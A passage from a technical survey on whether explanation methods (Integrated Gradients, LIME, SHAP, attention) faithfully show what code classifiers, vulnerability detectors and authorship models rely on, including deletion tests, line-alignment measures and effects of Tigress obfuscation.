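| Plain gradient | 0.856 | 0.858 |
| SHAP | 0.869 | 0.966 |

LEMNA resembles LIME but fits a mixture of linear models. Integrated Gradients had the best average across the four security classifiers in the study.

The study had no random control either, but comparing six methods partly makes up for this. On the Android detector, removing the instructions that LEMNA ranked highest hardly affected the prediction, while removing those that Integrated Gradients ranked highest affected it greatly, so the choice of instructions mattered. The test may still favour Integrated Gradients and LIME on *VulDeePecker*. Integrated Gradients usually starts from a baseline of zeros, and LIME sets random features to zero, so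 both may measure influence against the same replacement that the test uses.

Average deletion-test results don't show which method is right about a particular program. Integrated Gradients and LIME have practically equal averages on *VulDeePecker*, but for the buffer overflow, Integrated Gradients marked `wmemset` and LIME marked `memmove`. An analyst would have to run the deletion test on that slice to see which token matters more to the prediction.

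Warnecke and colleagues also found problems that a deletion test doesn't detect. In one malicious app, LRP gave 14 instructions a score above 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, while LEMNA gave 2,048 instructions a score that high, which is too many for an analyst to inspect. When the researchers ran LIME, LEMNA and SHAP repeatedly on the same *VulDeePecker* slices, on average fewer than half of the top ten tokens stayed the same between runs. The three gradient-based methods gave identical results every time.

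### Semicolons and brackets in *VulDeePecker*

Many of the tokens highlighted in *VulDeePecker* were semicolons, brackets and equals signs. Warnecke and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had overfitted, meaning it had learned peculiarities of its training data. A semicolon doesn't make code vulnerable, so a network that relies on one has probably learned a shortcut. Integrated Gradients did well in the deletion tests, which is some evidence that the network did use these tokens.

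The network processes tokens in order and may use semicolons to tell where statements end, rather than as a shortcut. Removing them would then change the prediction because the network could no longer process the statements properly. A deletion test can't distinguish these two uses, since the prediction depends on the semicolon in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher could check whether semicolons are unusually frequent or oddly placed in the vulnerable training examples.

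The network also didn't receive some of the evidence a person would look for. In the buffer overflow example, the 50-token limit cut off most of the code that sets up the destination buffer, so even a perfectly faithful highlight couldn't mark the missing code.

### A random control, and a retrained classifier

Li and colleagues included the missing control in their 2023 study. They trained a classifier to identify the authors of C++ files by 204 programmers, and it reached 88% accuracy. They then used each highlighting method to select ten of the about 800 features in a file, and measured how often those ten alone led to the same prediction as the full file. They ran this test on both the original classifier and a new one trained on the selected features.

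| How the ten features were chosen | Same prediction, original classifier | Same prediction, retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.96% | 2.45% |
| LIME | 0.49% | 3.43% |
| LEMNA | 0.49% | 1.96% |
| Earlier search method | 33.33% | 69.60% |
| Robin | 13.73% | 92.65% |

With the original classifier, LIME and LEMNA did worse than random choice. Their 0.49% is what guessing among 204 authors would give. This poor result would not have made either method's highlights look less convincing.

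Robin, the researchers' own method, trains one network to choose features and two others to predict the code's author, one from the chosen features and one from the rest. The first network learns to choose features so that the prediction from them succeeds and the prediction from the rest fails.

The gap between 13.73% and 92.65% is hard to interpret because it has two possible explanations. The original classifier may have failed because it had never processed files with only ten features, in which case the retrained classifier's result better reflects how informative those features are. But the network that chooses the features has access to the whole file, so its choice can itself reveal the author. If it always picked `scanf` for one programmer and `printf` for another, a retrained classifier could learn to tell them apart by that choice, even if the original classifier had ignored both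 calls. The 92.65% therefore shows that the original prediction can be recovered from the chosen features, but not that those features caused it.

The same study measured how similar a program's highlighted features remain when its style changes but its behaviour and predicted label don't. The score is the number of features highlighted in both versions divided by the number highlighted in either. On the author classifier, Robin scored 0.93, the earlier search method 0.37 and LIME 0.06. On a classifier that sorts programs by function, Robin scored only 0.53. Robin's lead is unsurprising because Li and colleagues trained it to select similar features for such pairs of programs. Some of the change in highlighting may also come from the classifier rather than the highlighting method, as with the renamed string-comparison program.

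### The smallest code that keeps a prediction

Program reduction removes code instead of scoring it. A tool deletes part of a program and restores that part if the prediction changes. It repeats this until any further deletion would change the prediction. The remaining code is supposed to be what the model needs.

Early tools removed tokens without regard to grammar, and only about 10% of the programs they generated were valid. In *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models*, Rabin, Hussain and Alipour (2022) removed whole branches of the syntax tree instead, so every intermediate program was valid. They tested this on two models that predict a Java method's name from its body, such as `swap` for a method that exchanges two variables. Their tool removed 20% more tokens on average than the earlier approach and took half the time.

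Rabin and colleagues also describe work by Suneja and colleagues, who reduced the code given to vulnerability detectors and checked whether the flaw remained. Sometimes the flaw was gone but the detector's prediction was the same, so the detector had relied on something else.

Code can be enough for a prediction without being the reason for it. *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) gives the example of a Java method that adds an item to a list, for which a model correctly predicted the name `addItem`. The model made the same prediction when only `log("Add item;");` was left, so a tool that deletes code while preserving the prediction could stop there. But removing that line from the full method barely changed the model's probabilities.

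Wang and colleagues therefore look for the smallest piece of code that is enough for the model to make the same prediction and whose removal changes that prediction. In the example, this piece is `mItems.add();`. The definition also handles redundant clues, such as two `scanf` calls that each identify the author. Removing one call doesn't change the prediction, but removing both does.

They applied the method to four models of code, including CodeBERT. To save time, their tool tries single statements, then pairs, then groups of three, and trims the statements it finds. In over a million programs, it never needed more than three statements, and the trimmed code never had more than 15 tokens. Often a single variable name was enough. None of these models identifies authors or labels whole programs as vulnerable, so a typical author classifier may well depend on more code.

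Integrated Gradients and SHAP often missed these pieces. In the `addItem` example, none of the five tokens that Integrated Gradients scored highest was part of `mItems.add();`. Integrated Gradients had good results on security classifiers, but those tests measured something different. A method passes an ordinary deletion test if removing many high-scoring tokens changes the prediction, which can happen even when the method ranks the few decisive tokens below several unimportant ones.

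### The objection from unfamiliar inputs

A weakness of all these tests is that the prediction may change simply because the input is strange, rather than because the classifier lost evidence. For example, removing `while`, `+=` and `--` from the 11-token loop in the number-adding program, `while (n > 0) sum += n--;`, leaves `(n > 0) sum n;`. No programmer writes this, and the classifier is unlikely to have processed anything like it in training. Li and colleagues raise this objection for code classifiers in particular.

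Replacing tokens instead of deleting them can still produce inputs unlike normal code. A vector of zeros corresponds to no token. An instruction that does nothing is real, but apps don't normally have hundreds of them scattered throughout. A method that consists only of `mItems.add();` is grammatically correct Java, but it looks nothing like a typical method.

The objection applies to keeping tokens as well as to removing them. In the `addItem` example, the model predicted the right name from `mItems.add();` alone and also from a slightly larger fragment. When Wang and colleagues removed any one of three unimportant parts from the larger fragment, the prediction changed, although `mItems.add` was still there. This inconsistency is a reason to distrust any single prediction on a partly deleted program.

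### Replies to the objection

Deleting highlighted tokens can change a prediction simply because the remaining code is unusual. The simplest control is to delete the same number of tokens at random. Files missing 30% of their tokens are unusual whichever tokens are removed, so any additional effect of removing the highlighted ones is more likely to come from lost evidence. The control is imperfect because removing the highlighted tokens may still produce stranger code than random removal does, for example if they include every semicolon.

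Another reply is to retrain the classifier. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features from all training and test examples, then trains a new classifier on what remains. Because the new classifier has seen examples with missing features in training, a loss of accuracy must come from lost information. But as Wang and colleagues point out, this tests a different classifier from the one that produced the scores. The new classifier may also learn clues that the old one ignored, so it could stay accurate even if the old one had depended entirely on the removed tokens.

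Wang and colleagues tested whether their results arose because reduced programs were unlike the training data. They added hand-labelled reduced programs to that data, retrained the model and searched again for the smallest decisive piece of code. They almost always found the same piece for the old and new models. This is good evidence that unfamiliarity did not produce the original results, because the new model had been trained on reduced programs. The two models could agree for other reasons, but it is hard to think of a likely one that would apply to nearly every program. The drawback is the work of labelling reduced programs.

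A more thorough solution is to train the classifier from the start on inputs with missing tokens. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes this for models that learn by filling in blanks. In pretraining, these models usually fill in 12% or 15% of the tokens, while a deletion test can blank out up to 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning may also make a model worse at handling blanks. The paper therefore fine-tunes the model to classify inputs with any combination of tokens blanked out. It then uses a statistical test to check that the blanked inputs resemble those the model was trained on, and compares blanking important tokens with blanking random ones.

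Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend this idea to pretraining. They require two things of a faithful explanation. The scores must predict, within a set tolerance, how the output changes when someone alters the input. The model must also have been trained on inputs altered in that way. For a token $x^i$ and an output score $\ell_y$, the relevance score is

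$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(\mathbf{x}) - \ell_y(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}$ is the input with a blank in place of the token. Their model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters and learned to restore text in which anything from none to all of the tokens was blank. A blank is therefore a normal input for it, and the subtraction measures what the model does without the token.

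Steerling-8B is a language model, but the approach should carry over to code classifiers. CodeBERT also learned to fill in blanks, so researchers could fine-tune it on partly blanked programs and then run the deletion test. This would not help an auditor explain an existing classifier. Training with random blanks also favors using several clues instead of one, so the new classifier may rely on different tokens from the original. Even after this training, deleting a token the classifier uses can leave the prediction unchanged if other tokens provide the same clue.

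### From ordinary to heavily obfuscated code

On ordinary code, deletion tests give fairly good evidence that some highlights contain tokens the classifier depends on. The results vary greatly with the highlighting method, and Integrated Gradients has done better than most. The evidence is much weaker for the exact ranking of the tokens, and it doesn't support reading the darkest token as the main reason for a prediction. For the author classifiers of Dipongkor and colleagues, a comparison with deleting random tokens is needed to show even that the classifiers depend on the highlighted tokens.

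None of these studies ran a deletion test with the same classifier on code before and after heavy obfuscation. Such a test would be valuable because nobody would need to understand the highlighted code. A researcher could train one classifier on both ordinary programs and their Tigress versions, with random tokens blanked out, and then compare the effects of deleting highlighted and random tokens on each version. If deleting highlighted tokens had a much larger effect on both versions, the highlights would be faithful even where people can't read them. If that difference disappeared on the Tigress versions, the highlights there would be unfaithful as well as unreadable. Horlboge and colleagues reported that they could not make sense of highlights on Tigress output, which is compatible with either result.

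## Comparisons of highlighted lines with known vulnerabilities

For some vulnerable functions, researchers know which lines contain the flaw, so they can check whether a highlight falls on those lines. They usually take the flawed lines to be the ones that developers deleted or changed to repair the vulnerability, as recorded in the project's version history. A highlight can do well in this comparison only if the detector relies on the flawed lines and the highlighting method reflects that, so researchers can't tell from a poor result alone which of the two failed.

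### Detection Alignment

Pintore and colleagues call their measure Detection Alignment. They add up the token scores in each line and rescale the sums to lie between 0 and 1. If $r_l$ is the rescaled score of line $l$, and $g_l$ is 1 for a flawed line and 0 for any other, then

$$\mathrm{DA} = \frac{\sum_l \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l, g_l)}$$

The measure divides the sum of the flawed lines' scores by the number of flawed lines plus the sum of all the other lines' scores. A highlight gets a perfect 1 only if every flawed line scores 1 and every other line scores 0. If the detector misses a vulnerable function, that function counts as 0.

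Here is a five-line function with invented scores, in which line 3 is flawed:

| Line | 1 | 2 | 3 (flawed) | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance score | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Smaller of $r_l$ and $g_l$ | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger of $r_l$ and $g_l$ | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The alignment is 0.4 / 3.1, or about 0.13. A uniform highlight, in which every line scores 1, would get 1/5 = 0.20. In a 20-line function with one flawed line, a uniform highlight would get 0.05.

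The measure also penalises highlights that spread over many lines. Suppose the flawed line in the 20-line function scores 1 and the other 19 lines score 0.4 each, for a total of 8.6. An analyst who started with the highest-scoring line would find the flaw immediately, but the alignment is only 1 / 8.6, or about 0.12.

### Nine detectors on one test set

Pintore and colleagues trained three transformer detectors separately on each of three datasets. The detectors were LineVul, which ranks lines by attention; a second detector based on CodeBERT; and one based on CodeT5, a model that both reads and generates code. The datasets were BigVul, which Fu and Tantithamthavorn used for LineVul; Devign; and PrimeVul, a newer collection with fewer duplicates and fewer wrong labels. They tested all nine trained detectors on the same 18,864 BigVul functions, 1,055 of which are vulnerable.

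| Training data | Detector | F1 | First-layer attention | Last-layer attention | AttnLRP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
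| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| PrimeVul | LineVul | below 0.01 | – | – | – | – |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

The two best detectors, with F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.93, had alignments between 0.08 and 0.12. Pintore and colleagues conclude that the detectors base most of their correct warnings on lines without a flaw, probably because they learned shortcuts.

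The detectors trained on Devign make this conclusion less certain. Their F1 scores were 0.10 to 0.13, and flagging every function in the test set would give about 0.11, so they barely distinguished vulnerable functions from harmless ones. But their alignments were as high as those of the good detectors, or higher. A detector can evidently reach an alignment of about 0.12 without being good at finding flaws. Alignment may depend more on things all the detectors share, such as the lengths of the functions and lines in the test set.

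### `strcpy` and `memcpy`

One example shows how a shortcut might arise. A function in BigVul copies a string with `strcpy`, which doesn't check whether the destination has enough room, and the line with this call is marked as flawed. The CodeBERT detector trained on Devign correctly flagged the function, but its first-layer attention was strongest on the function's signature and several lines after the flaw, including a call to `memcpy`, which copies a given number of bytes. The alignment was 0.042, the same as a uniform highlight would get on a 24-line function with one flawed line.

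Pintore and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. Of Devign's 10,018 vulnerable samples, 766 contained `memcpy` and only 36 contained `strcpy`. They suggest that the detector learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability.

This is plausible, but the counts cover only vulnerable samples. If `memcpy` is just as common in harmless functions, its presence doesn't help predict the label. A detector with an F1 of 0.13 is also weak evidence of what good detectors learn. Summing attention over each line favours long lines, which could explain the signature's dark highlighting even if the detector uses no shortcut. A better test would add a harmless `memcpy` call to many functions and count how often the detector's prediction changes.

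### Other explanations for low alignment

The highlights may be unfaithful, which is a serious concern for raw attention. But for the two best detectors, AttnLRP and Integrated Gradients gave lower alignments than first-layer attention. If these detectors relied mainly on the flawed lines, a more faithful method should have found more of them. However, Pintore and colleagues ran no deletion tests on these detectors, so nobody knows which of the four methods was the most faithful.

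A detector may also need to use lines that aren't flawed. To recognise a buffer overflow, it needs the size of the buffer, which may be declared ten lines before the faulty copy. Detection Alignment counts relevance assigned to that declaration as an error. When the flaw is a missing check, there may be no flawed line to highlight.

The labels are another problem, because a commit that repairs a vulnerability often changes unrelated code too. In *UntrustVul*, Nguyen Tung, Du and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such changes from BigVul's training set, starting with 8,736 vulnerable functions. They used a language model to compare each change with the published description of the vulnerability, which left 4,695 functions. They then kept only the 2,706 in which a conventional analysis tool also found a matching flaw. The second filter surely removed some correct labels, since such tools miss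 many vulnerabilities. But the first filter alone rejected 46% of the functions, so some highlights that count as wrong in BigVul may be right.

Vulnerable functions that a detector misses lower its average alignment, but not by much for the good detectors. With an F1 of 0.91, LineVul must have found at least 83% of the vulnerable functions, so leaving out the ones it missed would raise its first-layer alignment from 0.121 to 0.145 at most. Misses probably explain much of the low result for CodeT5 trained on PrimeVul, but they can't explain the result for CodeBERT trained on the same dataset. CodeBERT's F1 of 0.17 implies that it found at least 9% of the vulnerable functions. Its average alignment on those was at most 0.0005, far below what a uniform highlight would get on a function of ordinary length, so something else must have gone wrong, possibly in the calculation.

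The detectors also accept only 510 tokens of code, so they cut off the end of 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions (40%). If the flaw was in the missing part, no highlight could mark it. Pintore and colleagues don't give separate results for functions that fit. Even if all 426 truncated functions scored zero, LineVul's average on the other 629 would be only 0.20.

The paper reports no random or uniform baseline, which makes 0.12 hard to judge. The BigVul functions that Nguyen Tung and colleagues tested average 147 lines. On a function of that length with one flawed line, a uniform highlight would score 0.007, so 0.12 would be good by comparison. But short functions and functions with many flawed lines raise the average for a uniform highlight, perhaps considerably. Calculating this average for the 1,055 test functions would be easy and would show whether the highlights contain any information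 about where the flaws are.

### Graph-based detectors

Some detectors, like the network in *AutoFocus*, process a program as a graph. The nodes are typically statements, and the edges connect a statement to others that use its results or whose execution depends on it. GNNExplainer, a common highlighting method for such networks, gives each edge a random weight, then adjusts the weights so that the weighted graph still leads to the original prediction. The statements joined by the heaviest edges form the highlight.

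Nguyen Tung and colleagues compared two transformers (LineVul and SVulD) with two graph-based detectors (IVDetect and ReVeal). They used attention to highlight lines for the transformers and GNNExplainer for the others. Their measure of overlap is the number of lines that are both highlighted and flawed, divided by the number that are either. They call a correct warning untrustworthy if this overlap is 0.5 or less. The table gives the share of untrustworthy warnings:

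| Detector | Type | BigVul | MegaVul | SARD | PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | transformer | 81% | 90% | 87% | 89% |
| SVulD | transformer | 93% | 88% | 91% | 92% |
| IVDetect | graph | 64% | 92% | 89% | 93% |
| ReVeal | graph | 80% | 90% | 90% | 93% |

These results agree with those of Pintore and colleagues. Missed functions can't explain the low overlap between highlighted lines and known vulnerable lines, because only correct warnings are counted. Graph-based detectors did better on BigVul but not on the other datasets. Label noise is an unlikely explanation for the low overlap on SARD, which consists mostly of artificial programs with explicitly marked flaws.

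The 0.5 threshold is strict, though. If a highlight covers ten lines and only one is flawed, the overlap is at most 0.1, even if the flawed line is the darkest. The percentages therefore exaggerate how often a highlight would mislead someone who reads the darkest lines first.

A detector's confidence barely indicates whether its highlight is right. The rank correlation between confidence and overlap was 0.11 for SVulD and between −0.19 and −0.14 for the other detectors. For example, LineVul was almost 100% sure that one function was vulnerable. The flaw was a call that opens a file without checking whether a link redirects it elsewhere. That line received 8% of the relevance in the 11-line function, slightly less than an even share, while two lines in a different branch received 27% and 18%. SVulD was 94% sure that the function was vulnerable, but gave the flawed line 32%, more than any other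 line.

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared ten highlighting methods on four graph-based and three sequence-based detectors in *Beyond Fidelity*. They measured fidelity, a form of faithfulness, and coverage, the share of important lines that were highlighted. They measured coverage separately for lines that trigger a vulnerability and lines that a repair changes. For IVDetect with GNNExplainer on SARD, fidelity ranged from 74% to 92%, but coverage ranged from 7% to 64% for triggering lines and from 18% to 66% for repaired lines.

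One would expect high fidelity with low coverage if a detector relied on shortcuts. But fidelity varied widely between datasets and detectors, and Cheng and colleagues blame both the highlighting methods, which often chose unimportant features, and the detectors, which had learned irrelevant patterns.

### Models trained to find the flawed line

A detector that learns only from labels for whole functions has no direct incentive to find the flawed line. Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues, in *LocVul*, therefore trained a separate CodeT5 model on pairs of vulnerable functions and their flawed lines. Given a new function, the model writes out the lines it considers flawed. If it writes a line that isn't in the function, the system replaces it with the most similar real line. They compared this model with LineVul's attention ranking on BigVul, using the same CodeBERT detector to select functions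 for both:

| Measure | Attention ranking | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| A flawed line is among the first ten | 71.4% | 82.8% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 43.6% | 79.4% |
| Median number of harmless lines before the first flawed one | 2 | 0 |
| Flawed lines found by reading 1% of all the code | 28.6% | 29.8% |

The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first flawed line, so a first flawed line in second place counts as 50%. The trained model is clearly better at putting a flawed line first, but an analyst who has time to read only 1% of a large codebase would barely notice the difference.

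The attention ranking also looks much better here than on Detection Alignment, where it scored 0.12. At the median, an analyst reads two harmless lines before reaching a flawed one. The measures differ because a ranking doesn't reflect how much relevance the other lines receive. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues also removed functions whose flawed lines were unknown, and consider this the main reason their rebuilt attention ranking did 6.4 percentage points better than the original.

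In *X-LocVul*, Le and Huynh (2026) audited a similar system with three stages. A detector based on UniXcoder flags a function, CodeT5 writes the flawed line, and a small language model explains the vulnerability. The audit provides evidence about detection and localisation, but it doesn't test the faithfulness of highlights because the system uses none.

More than 90% of the statements CodeT5 wrote did not exactly match any line in the function. After the system replaced each statement with the real line whose text was most similar, its first choice was a flawed line in 84% of cases. Without this replacement the figure was 83%, and the difference was too small to establish an improvement. Le and Huynh no longer had the individual predictions behind these figures, so other researchers can't recheck them.

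The detector did much worse. On pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, its accuracy was between 49.7% and 50.3%, no better than chance. Under the audit's stricter rules against duplicates and against training on code newer than the test code, the F1 for vulnerable functions was 0.08 for the main detector, 0.04 for one based on CodeBERT, and 0.10 for a simple model based on individual words. LineVul's score of 0.91 on BigVul comes from a different and easier test.

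Finding the flawed line is a different task from detecting whether the flaw is still there, so a model can do the first in 84% of cases even when a detector fails at the second. CodeT5 learned to predict which line developers were likely to change in a function already known to be vulnerable, and a risky-looking call may be a good guess whether or not it is safe. A highlight on such a call would get a high alignment score even if the detector had not learned what made the call dangerous.

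Le and Huynh also tested whether extra training on labels for the type of each weakness improved detection. As a control, they shuffled the labels so that they no longer matched the functions. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.146 with the correct labels and 0.147 with the shuffled ones. Without the control, they might have concluded that the detector had learned something about kinds of weakness.

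In the last stage, two human raters judged the language model's explanations of 50 vulnerable functions. Giving the model the predicted line raised its average score for supporting evidence from 2.27 to 3.42 out of 5, but didn't improve its account of the cause. Even when the model had the correct line and weakness type, 87% of its explanations contained an unsupported claim.

### Tests for shortcuts that don't need highlights

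Pairs of vulnerable and repaired code test for shortcuts more directly than alignment does, because the result doesn't depend on a highlighting method. Cheng and colleagues repaired some vulnerable programs by hand. The detectors still labelled many of these as vulnerable, but they made fewer such mistakes on the original developers' repairs. This suggests that the detectors had learned to recognise the kinds of repair in their training data, rather than to detect whether the flaw was gone.

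Another approach is to add code that shouldn't affect the prediction. Graph-based detectors often replace names with placeholders such as `VAR1`, which removes one source of shortcuts, but they can also learn shortcuts from the shape of the graph. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025) gives two examples of such additions. Adding `printf("Benign")` creates a new node in the graph and adding `if (5!=5) return;` creates a new edge, but neither removes the vulnerability. The study found that irrelevant nodes and edges in SARD can lead to false correlations that affect a detector's predictions.

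Researchers can also try to train detectors not to rely on these shortcuts. *VISION* (2025) used a language model to make small changes to training functions, so that a graph-based detector had to learn what separates nearly identical vulnerable and harmless code. Accuracy on such pairs rose from 4.5% to 95.8%. The original detector had clearly relied on patterns that didn't distinguish the two versions. The higher accuracy is harder to interpret, because the language model's edits may leave traces that a detector can use as another shortcut.

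Nguyen Tung and colleagues inserted irrelevant lines into training functions as dead code, which never runs, to teach detectors to ignore them. The largest gain was for UniXcoder on SARD, a dataset it had not been trained on, where its F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.59. GraphCodeBERT improved only from 0.02 to 0.04 on the same data. UniXcoder's improvement is good evidence that shortcuts had held it back, but the average overlap between its highlights and the flawed lines rose only from 0.05 to 0.07.

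## Why highlights lose their meaning under heavy obfuscation

Horlboge and colleagues could not make sense of highlights on Tigress output, but they did not test why. At least four things could be responsible, and several may apply to the same file:

| Possible cause | A test for it |
|---|---|
| The reader can't understand the highlighted code | Give the reader a correct translation of it |
| The highlighted code no longer matches one construct in the original | Change one construct, obfuscate again with the same seed and see which parts of the output change |
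| The classifier has lost its evidence | Train it on obfuscated code and measure its accuracy |
| The relevance scores are unfaithful on such code | Compare deleting highlighted tokens with deleting random ones |

A translation helps someone who can't read bytecode, but it is useless if the classifier's predictions are no better than chance or if the highlighting method marks the wrong tokens.

### What becomes of a `scanf` call

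Suppose an author classifier relies on the line `scanf("%d", &n);` in the number-adding program, which reads a whole number into `n`. The way the transformations work suggests where the line's trace would end up after obfuscation, though this is an inference, not a measurement.

Renaming turns `n` into something like `z3c1f0a92be` and leaves the rest alone. A highlight on `scanf` is as readable as before.

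Literal encoding hides `"%d"` in a generated routine that writes the character codes 37 and 100, which stand for `%` and `d`. A programmer can decode a highlight on these numbers with a character table. Horlboge and colleagues found that Tigress also leaves an empty function in the file for every string it hides, so a classifier can still use the number of strings as a clue. A highlight on an empty function could faithfully show what the classifier used, but few readers would guess what it means.

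An indirect call removes the name `scanf` from the line. The program still needs the name to look up the function's address at run time, so a generated routine assembles it like the other strings, perhaps far from the call. The argument types remain, but C declares both `scanf` and `printf` to take a format string followed by any other arguments. Only those later arguments differ, since `scanf` needs the address of `n` and `printf` needs the value of `sum`.

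Virtualisation then moves the steps of the call into the bytecode array. Some numbers encode pushing the address of `n`, others encode fetching the format string, and another selects the handler that makes the call. If `printf` uses the same handler, a highlight on that handler applies to both lines of the original program.

| After this step | What remains of the call | What a highlight would mark |
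|---|---|---|
| Renaming | the call, with a meaningless variable name | the name `scanf` |
| Literal encoding | the call, and a routine that writes two characters | the name `scanf`, or two character codes |
| Indirect call | a call through a pointer, and a look-up elsewhere | a pointer and some argument types |
| Virtualisation | numbers in an array, and a handler | constants, or a handler that other calls may share |

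Translating the bytecode would therefore solve only part of the problem. The `scanf` line is now spread across the array, a handler, the look-up and two string routines, and that handler may correspond to several lines. Some highlighted code may not come from any line of the original source, because the obfuscation in the case study also merged randomly generated functions into the program.

The interpreter's loop can't help distinguish authors if every file has it. Integrated Gradients may still give the loop a high score, because the method compares the file with a baseline that has no loop. Explaining the difference between two authors' raw scores removes this effect if the loop contributes equally to both.

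Some of the interpreter is still informative, though. The `x++` example needed only seven handlers, and a program that does more needs others. The set of handlers therefore depends on the original code, and a classifier can use that set without processing the bytecode.

### How scores spread over a longer trace

A longer trace also makes the colours harder to interpret. This is again an inference, based on the completeness of Integrated Gradients and a few assumptions.

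Suppose the token `scanf` carried 0.6 of the change in output in the original program. After obfuscation its trace covers 300 tokens, and the classifier still gets the same 0.6 from them. The scores $r_i$ of these tokens then satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{300} r_i = 0.6, \qquad \bar{r} = \frac{0.6}{300} = 0.002$$

If the method divides the total evenly, each token gets 0.002, a colour too pale to notice.

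But the scores don't have to be equal, or all positive. If 150 tokens score 0.050 and the other 150 score −0.046, the total is still 7.5 − 6.9 = 0.6. Each positive token now looks 25 times as important as it would if the scores were equal. Half of the trace appears to count against the author, although all of it comes from one call that counted in the author's favour.

A simple model shows how the darkest tokens can mislead a reader. Suppose a file has 6,000 tokens, and the scores of the 300 trace tokens average 0.002 while those of the other 5,700 average zero. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 22 tokens will score above 0.027. About 20 of these will lie outside the trace, so a reader who starts with the darkest tokens will mostly be reading noise.

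The trace as a whole would still be detectable, because its 300 scores would add up to 0.6, give or take about 0.17 if they vary independently. But a reader would need to know which 300 tokens belong together, and the obfuscator has removed that information.

*Which Instructions Matter the Most* (Dannehl, Valenzuela and Kinder, 2025) gives this argument some indirect support. The study masked single instructions in compiled functions and measured how much a model's output changed. Masking an instruction changed the output less in functions that had more instructions.

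A network could also avoid the spreading by relying on one surviving token, such as a type in a copied header. The argument doesn't apply to the random forest in the case study, which gives the count of `int` one score for the whole file. In a long obfuscated file, that score may give thousands of places the same dark colour.

### Code beyond the input limit

Many transformers accept only 512 tokens. Tigress copies headers into the file, and `stdio.h` alone usually expands to hundreds of lines, so if a copied header comes first, the classifier may process nothing else. When most authors include `stdio.h` first, the header text contains hardly any evidence of who wrote the program.

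A developer can split the file into windows and classify each one, but each highlight explains only the prediction for its own window. The trace of the `scanf` call may span several windows.

*The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* attributes lower accuracy on obfuscated code to its increased token count. Its results table covers original, renamed and deobfuscated programs but not obfuscated ones, so the size of the drop is unclear. On the deobfuscated programs, a classifier that accepts 2,048 tokens was no more accurate than one limited to 512 (78.2% accuracy against 79.9%). The two also differ in architecture and size, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the token limit.

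### What classifiers still learn from obfuscated code

In the case study, the adaptive forest still attributed 59 of the 240 Tigress files correctly, so it had not lost all of its evidence. If it had, even a faithful and readable highlight would have explained only a guess.

Uhm, Kwon and Koo (2025), in *On the Learnability, Robustness, and Adaptability of Deep Learning Models*, tested a different task on compiled code. Their model decides whether two functions come from the same source code. They trained one version on functions obfuscated with Tigress and another on functions obfuscated with Obfuscator-LLVM, a tool that rewrites code during compilation and doesn't offer virtualisation. In the test, one function in each pair was obfuscated and the other was not. Half of the pairs matched, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. On functions that Tigress had virtualised, the results were:

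| Training data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigress | 0.876 | 0.989 | 0.760 |
| Obfuscator-LLVM | 0.599 | 0.980 | 0.203 |

The model trained on Tigress code found 76% of the matching pairs and raised few false alarms. It did no worse on virtualised functions than on functions where Tigress had only rewritten the arithmetic (accuracy 0.871). This is surprising because virtualisation replaces the whole body of a function.

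One possible reason is that the selection of handlers reveals a good deal about the original function. The model probably had little access to the bytecode, because it processed machine instructions and compilers normally store constant arrays, such as the bytecode, elsewhere in the file.

The training and test data may also overlap. All the Tigress programs came from coreutils, a package of small command-line tools that share much of their code. The researchers removed duplicates but don't report whether they kept all compiled versions of one source function on the same side of the split. If they didn't, the model may have recognised functions from its training data.

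A highlight could help to decide between these reasons. Uhm and colleagues name explanation methods as future work.

The model trained on the other obfuscator missed four out of five matching pairs. It must have learned patterns specific to that tool, and a faithful highlight would have marked many of them. But training on an obfuscator's output isn't always necessary. An earlier version, trained on ordinary code from more packages, did about as well overall on the Tigress pairs as the version trained on Tigress code.

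#### Calls with and without names

Dannehl and colleagues show why the name of a library function may matter so much. They studied two transformers, CLAP and jTrans, that turn a compiled function into a vector. They masked each instruction in turn and measured how similar the new vector was to the original, where 1 means no change. Both models were pretrained to fill in masks, so masked code was a familiar kind of input.

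In one example of seven instructions, masking the call to `free`, which releases memory, lowered the similarity to 0.498, while masking any other instruction left it at 0.932 or higher. Across the dataset, calls were more important than average in both models. Training produced this pattern, since it was largely absent in untrained copies.

For CLAP, calls with a resolved library name were much more important than average, while calls with an unknown target were close to average. An obfuscator that hides the name would therefore probably make a call less important to the model. The researchers worked with ordinary compiled code, so they didn't test this. Most calls with unknown targets led to functions inside the program, which may matter less for reasons other than the missing name.

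The other model, jTrans, gave great weight to `endbr64`, an instruction that marks permitted jump targets and otherwise does nothing. Compilers emit it only with certain settings, so the model had probably learned to recognise those settings. An obfuscator also leaves many traces that a classifier can learn to recognise. This matters most if different authors or malware families in the training data used different obfuscators.

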